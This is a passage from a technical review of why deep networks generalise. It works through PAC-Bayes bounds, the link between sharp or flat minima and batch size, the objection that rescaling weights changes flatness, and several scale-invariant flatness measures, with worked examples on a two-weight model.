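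average test loss ≤ average training loss + √( (‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

Both averages are over the noise in the weights. This is a simplified form of a theorem from McAllester and from Langford and Seeger, which Dziugaite and Roy (2017) use in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*.

The average training loss is low if w is at a minimum that is deep and stays flat at the scale of the noise. The next term, ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), is KL(Q‖P). It measures how far training has moved the weights from the centre of the prior, in units of the noise. The term log(m/δ) is there because the guarantee must fail with probability at most δ, and it is usually small. The denominator grows with the number of examples, which shrinks the whole penalty.

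The KL term comes from a short calculation. P and Q have the same variance, so their normalising constants cancel, and at a point v

log(q(v)/p(v)) = (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²) / (2σ²)

A draw from Q has the form v = w + σξ, where ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Substituting this gives

(‖w − w₀‖² + 2σ(w − w₀)·ξ) / (2σ²)

The average of ξ is zero, which leaves ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

For example, suppose the squared distance from the prior is 100, there are 50,000 training examples, and the failure probability is 5%. If the network tolerates noise of 0.1 on every weight, the KL term is 100/0.02 = 5,000 and log(m/δ) is 13.8. The square root is then √(5,013.8/99,998) ≈ 0.22, so the noisy network's average test loss is at most 0.22 above its average training loss. If the network tolerates noise of only 0.01, the KL term is 500,000 and the square root is about 2.24. Because the loss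 can never exceed 1, the bound gives no information in this example when the noise is below about 0.022.

A flat minimum gets a better guarantee because it tolerates more noise. When the KL term dominates, the square root is close to

‖w − w₀‖ / (2σ√m)

so doubling the tolerated noise halves it, while halving it by collecting more data takes four times as many examples. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, but it affects how hard it is to tolerate the noise. In a network with a million weights, noise of 0.1 on each weight typically moves the weights a distance of about 100, ten times as far as training moved them from w₀ in the example.

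The noise level has to be fixed before seeing the data, but we can list 100 levels in advance and choose the best one afterwards if we replace δ with δ/100. This raises the square root in the example only from 0.2239 to 0.2240.

Dziugaite and Roy showed that such a bound can be informative for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from each trained network, they used gradient descent to minimise the bound, adjusting the weights and a separate noise level for each weight. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which don't depend on the data. The table shows the true-label networks with the lowest and highest bounds, and a network trained on random labels.

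| Network | Weights | Test error after ordinary training | Test error with noisy weights | KL term | Bound on the noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | None (1.352) |

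Their bounds use the original form of the theorem, which is tighter than the square-root form when the training error is low. For the first network, the square-root form would give a bound of about 24.5% instead of 16.1%. Bounds that depend only on network size are much looser, since the best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million.

The KL terms also fit Hinton and van Camp's argument. The labels of 55,000 two-class examples contain at most 55,000 bits. The first network's KL term is 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, so its weights contain much less information than the labels. The KL term for the network trained on random labels is about 290,000 bits, more than five times the information in the labels.

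### Why sharpness needs a second measure

In the simplified bound, the KL term stays the same if a minimum is ten times as far from w₀ and tolerates ten times as much noise, so flatness alone cannot guarantee a low test loss. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point by splitting the noisy training loss into the loss at the trained weights and the "expected sharpness", the average rise in loss under noise. Larger noise raises the expected sharpness but lowers the KL term, so the two have to be judged together.

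Experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues support using both expected sharpness and the KL term. They trained image networks on parts of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. In some runs, the networks that had memorised random labels were flatter than those trained on true labels, by the worst-case measure of Keskar and colleagues. When expected sharpness was plotted against the KL term for many noise levels, the curves for true labels were clearly lower. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had larger norms.

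They also deliberately produced solutions of differing quality by training networks to fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled pictures plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 pictures perfectly, but their test error grew with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone tracked this increase poorly. The norm of the weights tracked it better, as did the norm and sharpness together.

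The joint measure did not fully explain the results of a third experiment. Networks with one hidden layer needed only 32 units to fit the MNIST training digits, but test error kept falling with more units. The measure improved up to 128 units but did not explain the drop in test error beyond that. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that none of the measures they examined was sufficient.

More recent work still pairs sharpness with complexity but relies less on the formula that combines them. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of a sharpness measure and a complexity measure, checking whether a trained network that scored lower than another on both also had a smaller generalisation gap. With suitable measures, it usually did across many architectures, training methods and data sets, although some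 cases remained unexplained. Sharpness measured over larger changes to the weights often worked much better than curvature at the minimum, which agrees with the role of the noise level in the PAC-Bayes bound. The best complexity measures described the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Position* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

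### What the bound leaves open

The bound covers a network's average loss when random noise is added to its weights, not the loss of the trained network itself. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the noisy networks made about twice as many test errors as the networks they started from. In principle, a trained network could instead do worse on new data than its noisy versions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this limitation with bounds that apply to the unmodified trained model.

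A bound is also only an upper limit on test loss. In the worked example, the bound is above 1 when the noise is 0.01, but the test loss may still be very low. A flat minimum near the prior's centre must therefore generalise, but a sharp one need not fail. Bounds do not reliably rank networks either. Dziugaite and Roy's larger network had a higher bound than the smaller one (22.3% against 16.1%) but a lower test error after ordinary training (1.5% against 1.8%, a difference of about 30 of 10,000 images).

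The theorem also does not show that flatness causes good generalisation. It holds however w is chosen, and good data could produce both a flat minimum and a low test loss. In the random-label experiment, for example, changing the labels changed both the noise that the network could tolerate and its test error. A causal test has to change flatness while keeping the data and the network the same.

### Large batches and sharp minima

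Batch size seemed to offer such a test. Practitioners had long noticed that networks trained with large batches fitted the training data as well as those trained with small batches but did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues proposed that large batches lead to sharp minima. On their account, the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys until they reach one wide enough to hold them. Large batches give more accurate gradients, so the weights stay in the first valley they enter.

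They compared batches of 256 examples with batches of 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. They trained six networks, each on MNIST, TIMIT (speech sounds), CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Every run used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and continued until the loss stopped improving. They ran each setting five times from different starting points, and average training accuracy was always above 98%. The sharpness figures use a box with r = 0.001.

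| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
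| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six networks, the large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate on test data, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Sharpness rose by a factor of about 167 on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and by a factor of about nine for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

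To find out when the difference arises, Keskar and colleagues also trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), saved the weights after each one, and continued with large batches from each saved point. Large-batch runs that started after only a few small-batch epochs still ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy. Runs that started after enough small-batch epochs reached flatter minima and higher test accuracy. They concluded that small-batch training had by then found a flat region, where large-batch training could converge.

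Keskar and colleagues' attempts to repair large-batch training weaken the link between sharpness and accuracy. When they trained the four CIFAR networks on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored pictures, large batches gave higher test accuracy than small ones on two of them, the deep CIFAR-100 network (65.88% against 63.05%) and the deep CIFAR-10 network (90.26% against 89.82%). They considered the remedy incomplete because the large-batch minima were still sharp, with sharpness values of 271 and 469. But if sharpness were the reason for poor test accuracy, these networks should have done worse than the small-batch ones.

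Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the worse generalisation of large-batch training to its taking fewer updates in the same number of epochs. With 50,000 examples, a batch of 128 gives about 391 updates per epoch, and a batch of 4,096 gives about 12. They found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, for every batch size, so runs with fewer updates end closer to where they started.

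They changed large-batch training in three ways, each added to the one before:

1. They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, about 5.7 for 4,096 and 128. The variance of a single update is proportional to η²/M for batch size M, so this keeps it constant.
2. They applied batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the batch, to groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch.
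3. They trained for more epochs, so that the number of updates was the same as with small batches.

For a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. Adding the three changes one after another raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, 90.50% and then 93.07%. With all three changes, large-batch training beat small-batch training on five of six networks and trailed by 0.13 points on the sixth. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that further steps at the high initial learning rate help even when training and validation error show no visible change.

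This refutes the idea that large batches inherently generalise worse, but it provides little evidence about flatness. Hoffer and colleagues assume in their explanation that flat minima matter. They argue that the weights must travel at least a distance d to reach a minimum of width d, and that the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with d. Their tables report accuracy but not sharpness, so they do not show whether the better large-batch solutions were also flatter. The last change also removes the computational saving, because the large-batch runs process up to 32 times as many examples.

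Goyal and colleagues soon showed that large batches can save time. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size after a warm-up. With learning rate η and batch size M, an epoch of N examples has N/M updates, each with variance proportional to η²/M, so the total noise per epoch is proportional to Nη²/M². Raising η in proportion to M keeps this total constant, while raising it in proportion to √M keeps only the noise per update constant. Hoffer and colleagues found that proportional scaling, the rule of thumb that Simon and colleagues describe, worked less well on CIFAR-10.

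Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, try to give the batch-size argument a firmer basis. They measure curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Under their assumptions, SGD is exponentially more likely to end near minima that are flat in this sense, and a PAC-Bayes bound links the same measure to test loss. Some of the assumptions fail in practice. In their experiments, the gradient noise had the predicted directions but not the predicted size. The theory also requires the Fisher matrix to be invertible near every minimum, but in the model y = abx it is not, because moving along the hyperbola changes no prediction. They predict that their sharpness measure is proportional to η/B, where η is the learning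 rate and B is the batch size. At a fixed learning rate, smaller batches would therefore give sharper minima by this measure, the opposite of what Keskar and colleagues found with their own.

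## The objection that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled

The arguments from description length, weight noise and batch size all use the sharpness of a minimum to draw conclusions about the network. In the two-weight model, however, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute y = x, even though the larger Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at the first and 200.02 at the second. Dinh and colleagues showed that ordinary ReLU networks can also compute the same function at minima of different sharpness. Rescaling the weights of a network that generalises well can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

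### Rescaling two layers

A ReLU unit satisfies ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) for every positive number α. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Multiplying W₁ by α and dividing W₂ by α changes no output, so the training loss stays the same:

L(αW₁, W₂/α) = L(W₁, W₂)

Differentiating both sides twice gives the Hessian at the new point. Each derivative with respect to a first-layer weight brings a factor 1/α, and each derivative with respect to a second-layer weight brings a factor α. Write H₁₁ and H₂₂ for the second derivatives within each layer, and H₁₂ and H₂₁ for the mixed ones. The new Hessian is

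```
| H₁₁/α²   H₁₂    |
| H₂₁      α²H₂₂  |
```

In the two-weight model, all four entries of the Hessian at (1, 1) are 2. Rescaling with α = 10 moves the weights to (10, 0.1), where the diagonal entries are 0.02 and 200 and the mixed entries are still 2. With α = 100, the larger eigenvalue is about 20,000.

Starting from any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. The Hessian at a minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so a nonzero one must have a positive diagonal entry. If that entry belongs to the second layer, raising α makes it grow without limit, and if it belongs to the first, lowering α does the same. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as any diagonal entry, so it also grows without limit. So does the trace, which is at least as big as the largest eigenvalue.

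The worst loss within a ball of radius r around a minimum also depends on how the weights are scaled. If we shrink the first layer until its norm equals r and enlarge the second layer to match, the ball contains a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. With r = 0.1, for example, (0.1, 10) lies on the hyperbola, and the ball around it contains (0, 10), where the loss is 1. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with the version of this measure that Keskar and colleagues computed in random subspaces.

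Rescaling can make most of the curved directions at a minimum steep, so its effect can't be dismissed as a few steep directions in a wide valley. In a deeper network, one can divide every weight matrix except the smallest by β and multiply the smallest by the power of β that restores the function. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest matrix has n weights, a large enough β pushes at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen number. For example, if the Hessian has rank 50,000 and the smallest matrix is the last layer, with 6,000 weights, at least 44,000 directions can be made steep.

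The problem is not confined to ReLU units, since a programmer can also describe the same network with different coordinates. For a single weight θ with a minimum at c, Dinh and colleagues use the new coordinate

η = (θ − c) · ((θ − c)² + s)ᵏ

At the minimum, dη/dθ is sᵏ, so the curvature with respect to η is the old curvature divided by s²ᵏ. With s = 0.01, choosing k = 1 makes the minimum 10,000 times sharper, and choosing k = −¼ makes it ten times flatter. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, also changes coordinates by writing a weight vector as a length times v/‖v‖. Multiplying v by a positive number leaves the network's function unchanged but can make the curvature with respect to v arbitrarily large or small.

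Dinh and colleagues trace the conflict to the arguments for flat minima. The KL divergence between two distributions over weights does not change when both move to new coordinates, but flatness does. A PAC-Bayes bound fixes the prior in advance, so rescaling a trained network moves only the other distribution. If the prior is centred at (0.5, 0.5), rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises their squared distance from the centre from 0.5 to about 90.4 and reduces the noise they tolerate. The bound gets worse while the test loss of the network itself stays the same, so scaling alone can make the bound bad.

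### Why rescaling cannot make a bad solution arbitrarily flat

If one minimum generalises better than another, a third minimum generalises as well as the better one and is sharper than both, as measured by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. No theorem that covers every setting of the weights can therefore show that minima that are sharp in this sense generalise badly.

The argument does not work in the other direction. Write T₁ and T₂ for the traces of H₁₁ and H₂₂. After rescaling, the full trace is

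T₁/α² + α²T₂

which is never less than 2√(T₁T₂). On the hyperbola this floor is 4, and the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) reach it. A network that has memorised random labels has a floor of its own, and no rescaling of its two layers takes it lower. The ReLU argument therefore doesn't show that flat minima can generalise badly. That takes a separate argument, which Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, supply for some two-layer ReLU networks whose flattest solutions fail on new data.

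The objection also doesn't show that training ever ends at a badly scaled point. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant in the two-weight model, so a run from (0.5, 0.3) ends near (1.04, 0.96), where the larger eigenvalue is 4.01. To end at (10, 0.1), a run would have to start with a² − b² = 99.99. Larger steps make such an ending even less likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the eigenvalue can't exceed 20 at a minimum where training settles, so gradient descent can't settle at any minimum on the hyperbola where a is above about 3.15. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* gives a related reason, which is that sharp minima that generalise well exist but take up little volume, so training rarely finds them.

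This reply answers the extreme cases but not the moderate ones. A run from (3, 0.1) with very small steps ends near (3.02, 0.33), where the larger eigenvalue is 18.4, more than four times the value after the run from (0.5, 0.3). Yet both runs learn y = x, and both endpoints are stable at a learning rate of 0.1. Two trained networks can thus differ in measured sharpness because of their starting weights alone, and comparisons of many networks will mix such differences with any that matter.

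### Measuring curvature relative to a metric

A step of 0.1 in one weight may be a small change or a large one, depending on the coordinates. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that this is why flatness changes when the weights are rescaled. Every statement about curvature depends on a rule for measuring small steps, called a metric. At each point, the metric is a matrix G that gives a small step v the squared length vᵀGv. Researchers usually take G to be the identity matrix, leave it out of the formula and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates.

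Their remedy is to compute the eigenvalues, trace or determinant of

G⁻¹H

instead of H. Suppose that new coordinates ψ replace the old ones w, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to w. At a minimum, the Hessian becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and the metric becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. In the product, the factors cancel and leave JG⁻¹HJ⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H.

For the two-weight model, let the new coordinates be 10a and b/10. The network with a = b = 1 then has coordinates (10, 0.1), and its Hessian in them has diagonal entries 0.02 and 200. The identity metric becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 100. Dividing the rows of the Hessian by these entries gives

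```
| 2      200 |
| 0.02   2   |
```

whose trace is 4 and whose determinant is 0. The eigenvalues are 0 and 4, as they were before the change.

This answers the objection about relabelling one point, but not yet the objection about two different points in the same coordinates. If we use the identity metric everywhere, the settings a = 10, b = 0.1 and a = b = 1 still have eigenvalues of 200.02 and 4 respectively. Kristiadi and colleagues make the same distinction and leave symmetries of this kind to future work. They offer a safeguard for measures that others propose, not a measure that predicts generalisation.

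Their result also leaves the choice of metric open, and that choice can determine which minima are flattest. For positive weights, let u = log a and v = log b. The loss becomes (eᵘ⁺ᵛ − 1)², and its Hessian at every minimum has all four entries equal to 2. If the metric is the identity in u and v, all the minima on that branch of the hyperbola are equally flat. If it is the identity in a and b, (1, 1) is the flattest. Both conclusions remain true under any later change of coordinates, provided that the metric is transformed too.

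### Weakness instead of flatness

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Michael Timothy Bennett goes further. He argues that sharpness cannot cause anything about a network's predictions, because rescaling the weights can create sharpness without changing any prediction. He attributes generalisation instead to weakness, a property of the function the network has learned.

The definition of weakness comes from Bennett (2023), *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*. It starts from a finite vocabulary of yes-or-no facts about the world. A statement is a set of these facts that can all hold together. Its extension is the set of all statements that contain it, that is, every more detailed description that agrees with it. The weakness of a hypothesis is the number of statements in its extension, so a weak hypothesis rules out little.

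Bennett's example has six longer statements over eleven facts, and two hypotheses fit the known cases. The hypothesis {z} uses one fact and agrees with two of the six statements, so a rule that prefers short descriptions picks it. The hypothesis {j, k} uses two facts and agrees with four statements, so a rule that prefers weak hypotheses picks it. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) makes the contrast general, claiming that simplicity is a property of a hypothesis's form and generalisation is a property of its function, so any link between them depends on how one interprets the form.

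The argument for weakness is based on counting. Suppose the full task may involve N further statements, and a hypothesis permits k of them. If every selection of further statements is equally likely to be the right one, the hypothesis permits the whole selection with probability 2ᵏ/2ᴺ, so each additional permitted statement doubles the chance of success. Bennett tested this on binary arithmetic with four bits of input and four of output, which gives 16 cases. Given 10 cases of addition, the weakest hypothesis recovered the complete rule in 27% of trials and the shortest in 13%. For multiplication, the rates were 16% and 8%.

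The 2026 paper applies the idea to neural networks by defining weakness as the volume of completions compatible with the learned function, in what Bennett calls the learner's embodied language. He proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best worst-case result when the probability of future demands doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. He also argues that PAC-Bayes bounds work because they correlate with weakness.

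His main experiment compares 100 networks with identical architecture and training. On MNIST, the correlation with generalisation was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness. A measure of simplicity did not predict generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing pictures, the correlation for weakness was 0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive.

These figures are weaker support than the paper's title suggests. A correlation of 0.374 accounts for about 14% of the variation. The negative correlation for sharpness means that flatter networks generalised better, as the older view predicts. With 100 networks, chance alone would produce a correlation that large only about one time in forty. The two correlations differ by 0.15 in size, which sampling error could explain unless the two measures are themselves closely related.

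*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* also bases its argument on the amount of data. On MNIST, the advantage that Bennett reports for large batches fell from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. He concludes that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder, not a cause. But many causes matter less when other conditions are good. In the PAC-Bayes bound, the penalty for tolerating little noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports that more data enlarges the minima that generalise well, which makes them easier for training to find. Under both accounts, the effect should fade as data increases. Bennett's advantage is also a poor stand-in for the effect that flat minima were meant to explain, because it went to large batches, whereas Keskar and colleagues found an advantage for small ones.

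The causal argument also has a gap. Sharpness at the final weights cannot affect test loss directly, since test loss depends only on the function, but sharpness can affect which function training learns. To learn y = cx, the two-weight model needs ab = c. Rescaling the weights can raise the larger eigenvalue at such a point but cannot lower it below 4|c|. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where this eigenvalue is at most 20, so it cannot settle on any slope above 5.

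Weakness does not depend on the weights, but it does depend on the choice of language, because the number of compatible statements changes with the vocabulary. Bennett states that his theorem assumes a chosen finite vocabulary and uniformly distributed tasks. For a neural network, he suggests that the architecture determines the vocabulary. A trained network gives one definite output for each input, so to say what it leaves open, one must also decide which differences in output count.

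### Repaired measures

Other researchers have kept curvature but tried to remove its dependence on scale. They measure a change in a weight relative to something else, such as the size of the weight or the change's effect on the output.

**Normalised flatness**, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed in 2020, starts from the trade-off in PAC-Bayes bounds between the training loss under noise and the KL term. For each weight matrix W, they let the noise on the weight from unit j to unit i have standard deviation σᵢτⱼ and choose the best values. Apart from constants, the measure for the matrix is the minimum over all σ and τ of

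Σ ( Hᵢⱼ(σᵢτⱼ)² + Wᵢⱼ²/(σᵢτⱼ)² )

where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ. Adding up the matrices gives the measure for the network. In the two-weight model, the term for a is the minimum of 2b²s + a²/s over positive s, which is 2√2 · |ab|. The term for b is the same, so the total is about 5.66 everywhere on the hyperbola. The cost is an estimate of the diagonal of the Hessian and a minimisation that becomes convex in the logarithms of σ and τ.

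**Relative flatness** comes from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, who ask what flatness has to do with unseen data. They split a network into a part that computes features φ(x) and a layer W that acts on them. Multiplying the features by I + A has the same effect as changing the weights:

W(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (W + WA)φ(x)

A network whose loss hardly rises under proportional changes to W therefore also tolerates changes to the features of its training examples. If the labels are constant near each example, and the training examples represent the data well, this tolerance makes the test loss low. Both conditions are assumptions about the data and the features. The measure is

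Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ)

over all pairs of rows wₛ and wₜ of W, where Hₛₜ is the block of second derivatives for that pair and a smaller value means a flatter minimum. On the hyperbola it equals 2 whichever layer one uses.

Relative flatness also distinguishes solutions with the same ordinary curvature. When the line ux + v is fitted to the single example x = 1, y = 1, the Hessian is the same at every exact fit. Relative flatness is 4(u² + v²), which is 4 for the line with u = 1 and v = 0 and 724 for the line with u = −9 and v = 10, only because the second line has larger weights. Petzka and colleagues note that for ordinary least squares their measure reduces to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights.

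The measure is described as invariant under rescaling of layers and of neurons. It does not change when a whole layer or the neurons that W feeds into are rescaled, but it can change when just one of the neurons that feed into W is rescaled. The forerunner, *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), avoids this problem. It computes wᵀHw for each neuron, where w is the column of weights leaving that neuron, and proves invariance under any positive rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function.

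Relative flatness needs the Hessian of only one layer. For a last layer followed by softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, there is an exact formula. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, extend such a formula to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, when the network averages each filter's output before classifying. For one image, the trace of the Hessian is

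‖φ̄‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ̄ is the average of the image patches that reach the layer and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. Computing it costs about as much as ordinary training, while treating the convolution as a fully connected layer would be far too expensive.

Relative flatness also depends on the scale of the classifier's weights. With two classes, a single feature equal to 1 and classifier weights 0 and m, it is m²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the second class. This gives 0.42 for m = 2 and 0.0045 for m = 10. Multiplying the classifier's weights by five changes no predicted label, but it makes this correctly classified example look about ninety times flatter because the network becomes more confident. None of the repairs corrects for this rescaling, because it changes the predicted probabilities.

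**Adaptive sharpness** lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. Kwon and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for a variant of SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), a training method that lowers the worst loss found near the current weights. It is

max L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε with Σ (εᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

For small ρ at a minimum, this is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of diag(|w|) H diag(|w|), where diag(|w|) is the diagonal matrix with the sizes of the weights. On the hyperbola, for positive a and b,

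```
| a  0 |   | 2b²   2  |   | a  0 |     | 2a²b²  2ab   |     | 2  2 |
| 0  b | · | 2    2a² | · | 0  b |  =  | 2ab    2a²b² |  =  | 2  2 |
```

The matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 4 at every point. It is also the Hessian in the coordinates log a and log b, so adaptive sharpness amounts to choosing the identity metric for the logarithms of the weights. Rescaling individual weights does not change adaptive sharpness if the function stays the same. Training methods approximate the maximum with one extra gradient per step. The result depends on the radius ρ, and a weight that is exactly zero cannot move.

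**Fisher-metric sharpness** takes the Fisher information matrix as the metric G, so that the length of a step reflects how much the predictions change. The measure is

tr(G⁻¹H)

Jang and colleagues proposed an invariant measure based on this matrix in 2022, and Ahmed and colleagues use the trace above. G depends on the weights only through the function, so rescaling the weights changes G in the way that Kristiadi and colleagues require. Their result therefore holds for different points with the same function, not only for relabelled points.

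G has no inverse in the model y = abx, which is typical of overparametrised networks. As Kristiadi and colleagues point out, G is therefore not a valid metric there. G also has one entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store for a large network. Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonals of G and H, add a small constant λ to each entry of G before dividing, and acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. In the two-weight model with λ = 0.01, it gives 1.99 at (1, 1) and 1.67 at (10, 0.1), so the second point looks slightly flatter even though its curvature is fifty times as large.

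If we instead ignore the directions in which G is zero, the measure becomes exactly invariant, but it is uninformative when the network fits the training data exactly under squared error. At such a fit, H and G are built from the gradients of the outputs in the same way, so they are equal if G is computed on the training inputs. The trace of G⁻¹H then counts the independent gradients, and this count is usually the number of training examples, whether the network has learned true labels or memorised random ones.

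The table gives these measures for a linear network with two hidden neurons, y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, on the single example x = 1, y = 1. All five weight settings compute y = x.

| Setting | (a₁, a₂) | (b₁, b₂) | Largest eigenvalue | Normalised | Relative, output layer | Adaptive | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One active neuron | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 5.66 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, rescaled | (10, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 200.02 | 5.66 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
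| Two identical neurons | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5.66 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One active, one idle | (1, 5) | (1, 0) | 54 | 5.66 | 52 | 4 | 1 |
| Partly cancelling neurons | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 14 | 16.97 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Every repaired measure passes Dinh and colleagues' test, which is the step from the first row to the second. Other changes that preserve the network's function still affect most of these measures. Splitting a neuron halves adaptive sharpness, and adding an idle neuron with a large input weight multiplies relative flatness by 26.

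### Removing the symmetry altogether

**Quotient flatness** is flatness measured on the quotient, the set of points formed by merging all weight settings related by a symmetry. In the two-weight model, rescaling connects all the points on one branch of a hyperbola, so when both weights are positive, the product t = ab identifies each merged point. The loss becomes (t − 1)², which has one minimum, with curvature 2.

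*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on this smaller space. The trace requires a metric there, and the ordinary distance between weights does not provide one. The hyperbolas ab = 1 and ab = 1.1 are about 0.07 apart near (1, 1) but 0.01 apart near (10, 0.1), so the distance between the two points they merge into has no single value. Miyagawa therefore fixes a metric in advance. The choice matters when we compare different functions. An exact fit with ab = 3 has the same curvature as one with ab = 1 if steps are measured in t itself, but nine times as much if they are measured in proportion to t.

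At an exact fit with squared error, quotient flatness equals the average squared length of the outputs' gradients on the quotient, so computing it takes one gradient per training example. From there, Miyagawa builds a chain of results:

1. Suppose that near the minimum, a step of SGD does not increase the expected squared distance from it. Then quotient flatness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate.
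2. Small quotient flatness limits how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the training inputs. The limit also contains the size of the first-layer weights and the length of the shortest input.
3. If new inputs lie close enough to the training inputs, a limited response to changes in the input gives a bound on test loss.

With η = 0.1, the limit in step 1 is 20 for single examples and 300 for batches of 15, which fits the idea that small batches favour flat minima. Miyagawa tested the bound on a ReLU network with ten hidden neurons and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 were stable, and all 11 satisfied the bound.

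The SGD in step 1 takes its steps on the quotient, using the chosen metric, whereas the SGD that people run takes steps in the weights. A learning rate that works near (1, 1) can then overshoot near (10, 0.1), so the path of ordinary SGD on the quotient depends on the scaling that the quotient removes. Step 2 also brings the scaling back, because the size of the first layer depends on which weight setting one picks to represent each merged point.

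| Measure | Unchanged by | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised flatness | Rescaling of layers and neurons | The diagonal of the Hessian and a convex minimisation |
| Relative flatness | Rescaling of whole layers and of the neurons that the chosen layer leads into | Second derivatives of one layer, with exact formulas for some last layers |
| Adaptive sharpness | Any function-preserving rescaling of individual weights | About one extra gradient, for a chosen radius |
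| Fisher-metric sharpness | Any smooth, invertible change that preserves the function | A matrix too large for big networks, or an approximation that is not exactly invariant |
| Quotient flatness | The symmetries that one decides to remove | One gradient per example, and a choice of metric |

### A proxy that changes while the network does not

An invariant formula can lose its invariance on the way into practice. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a shortcut for relative flatness in the last layer of a classifier. For one example with features h, classifier weights W and predicted probabilities p, the exact measure is

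‖h‖² · tr(WᵀPW)

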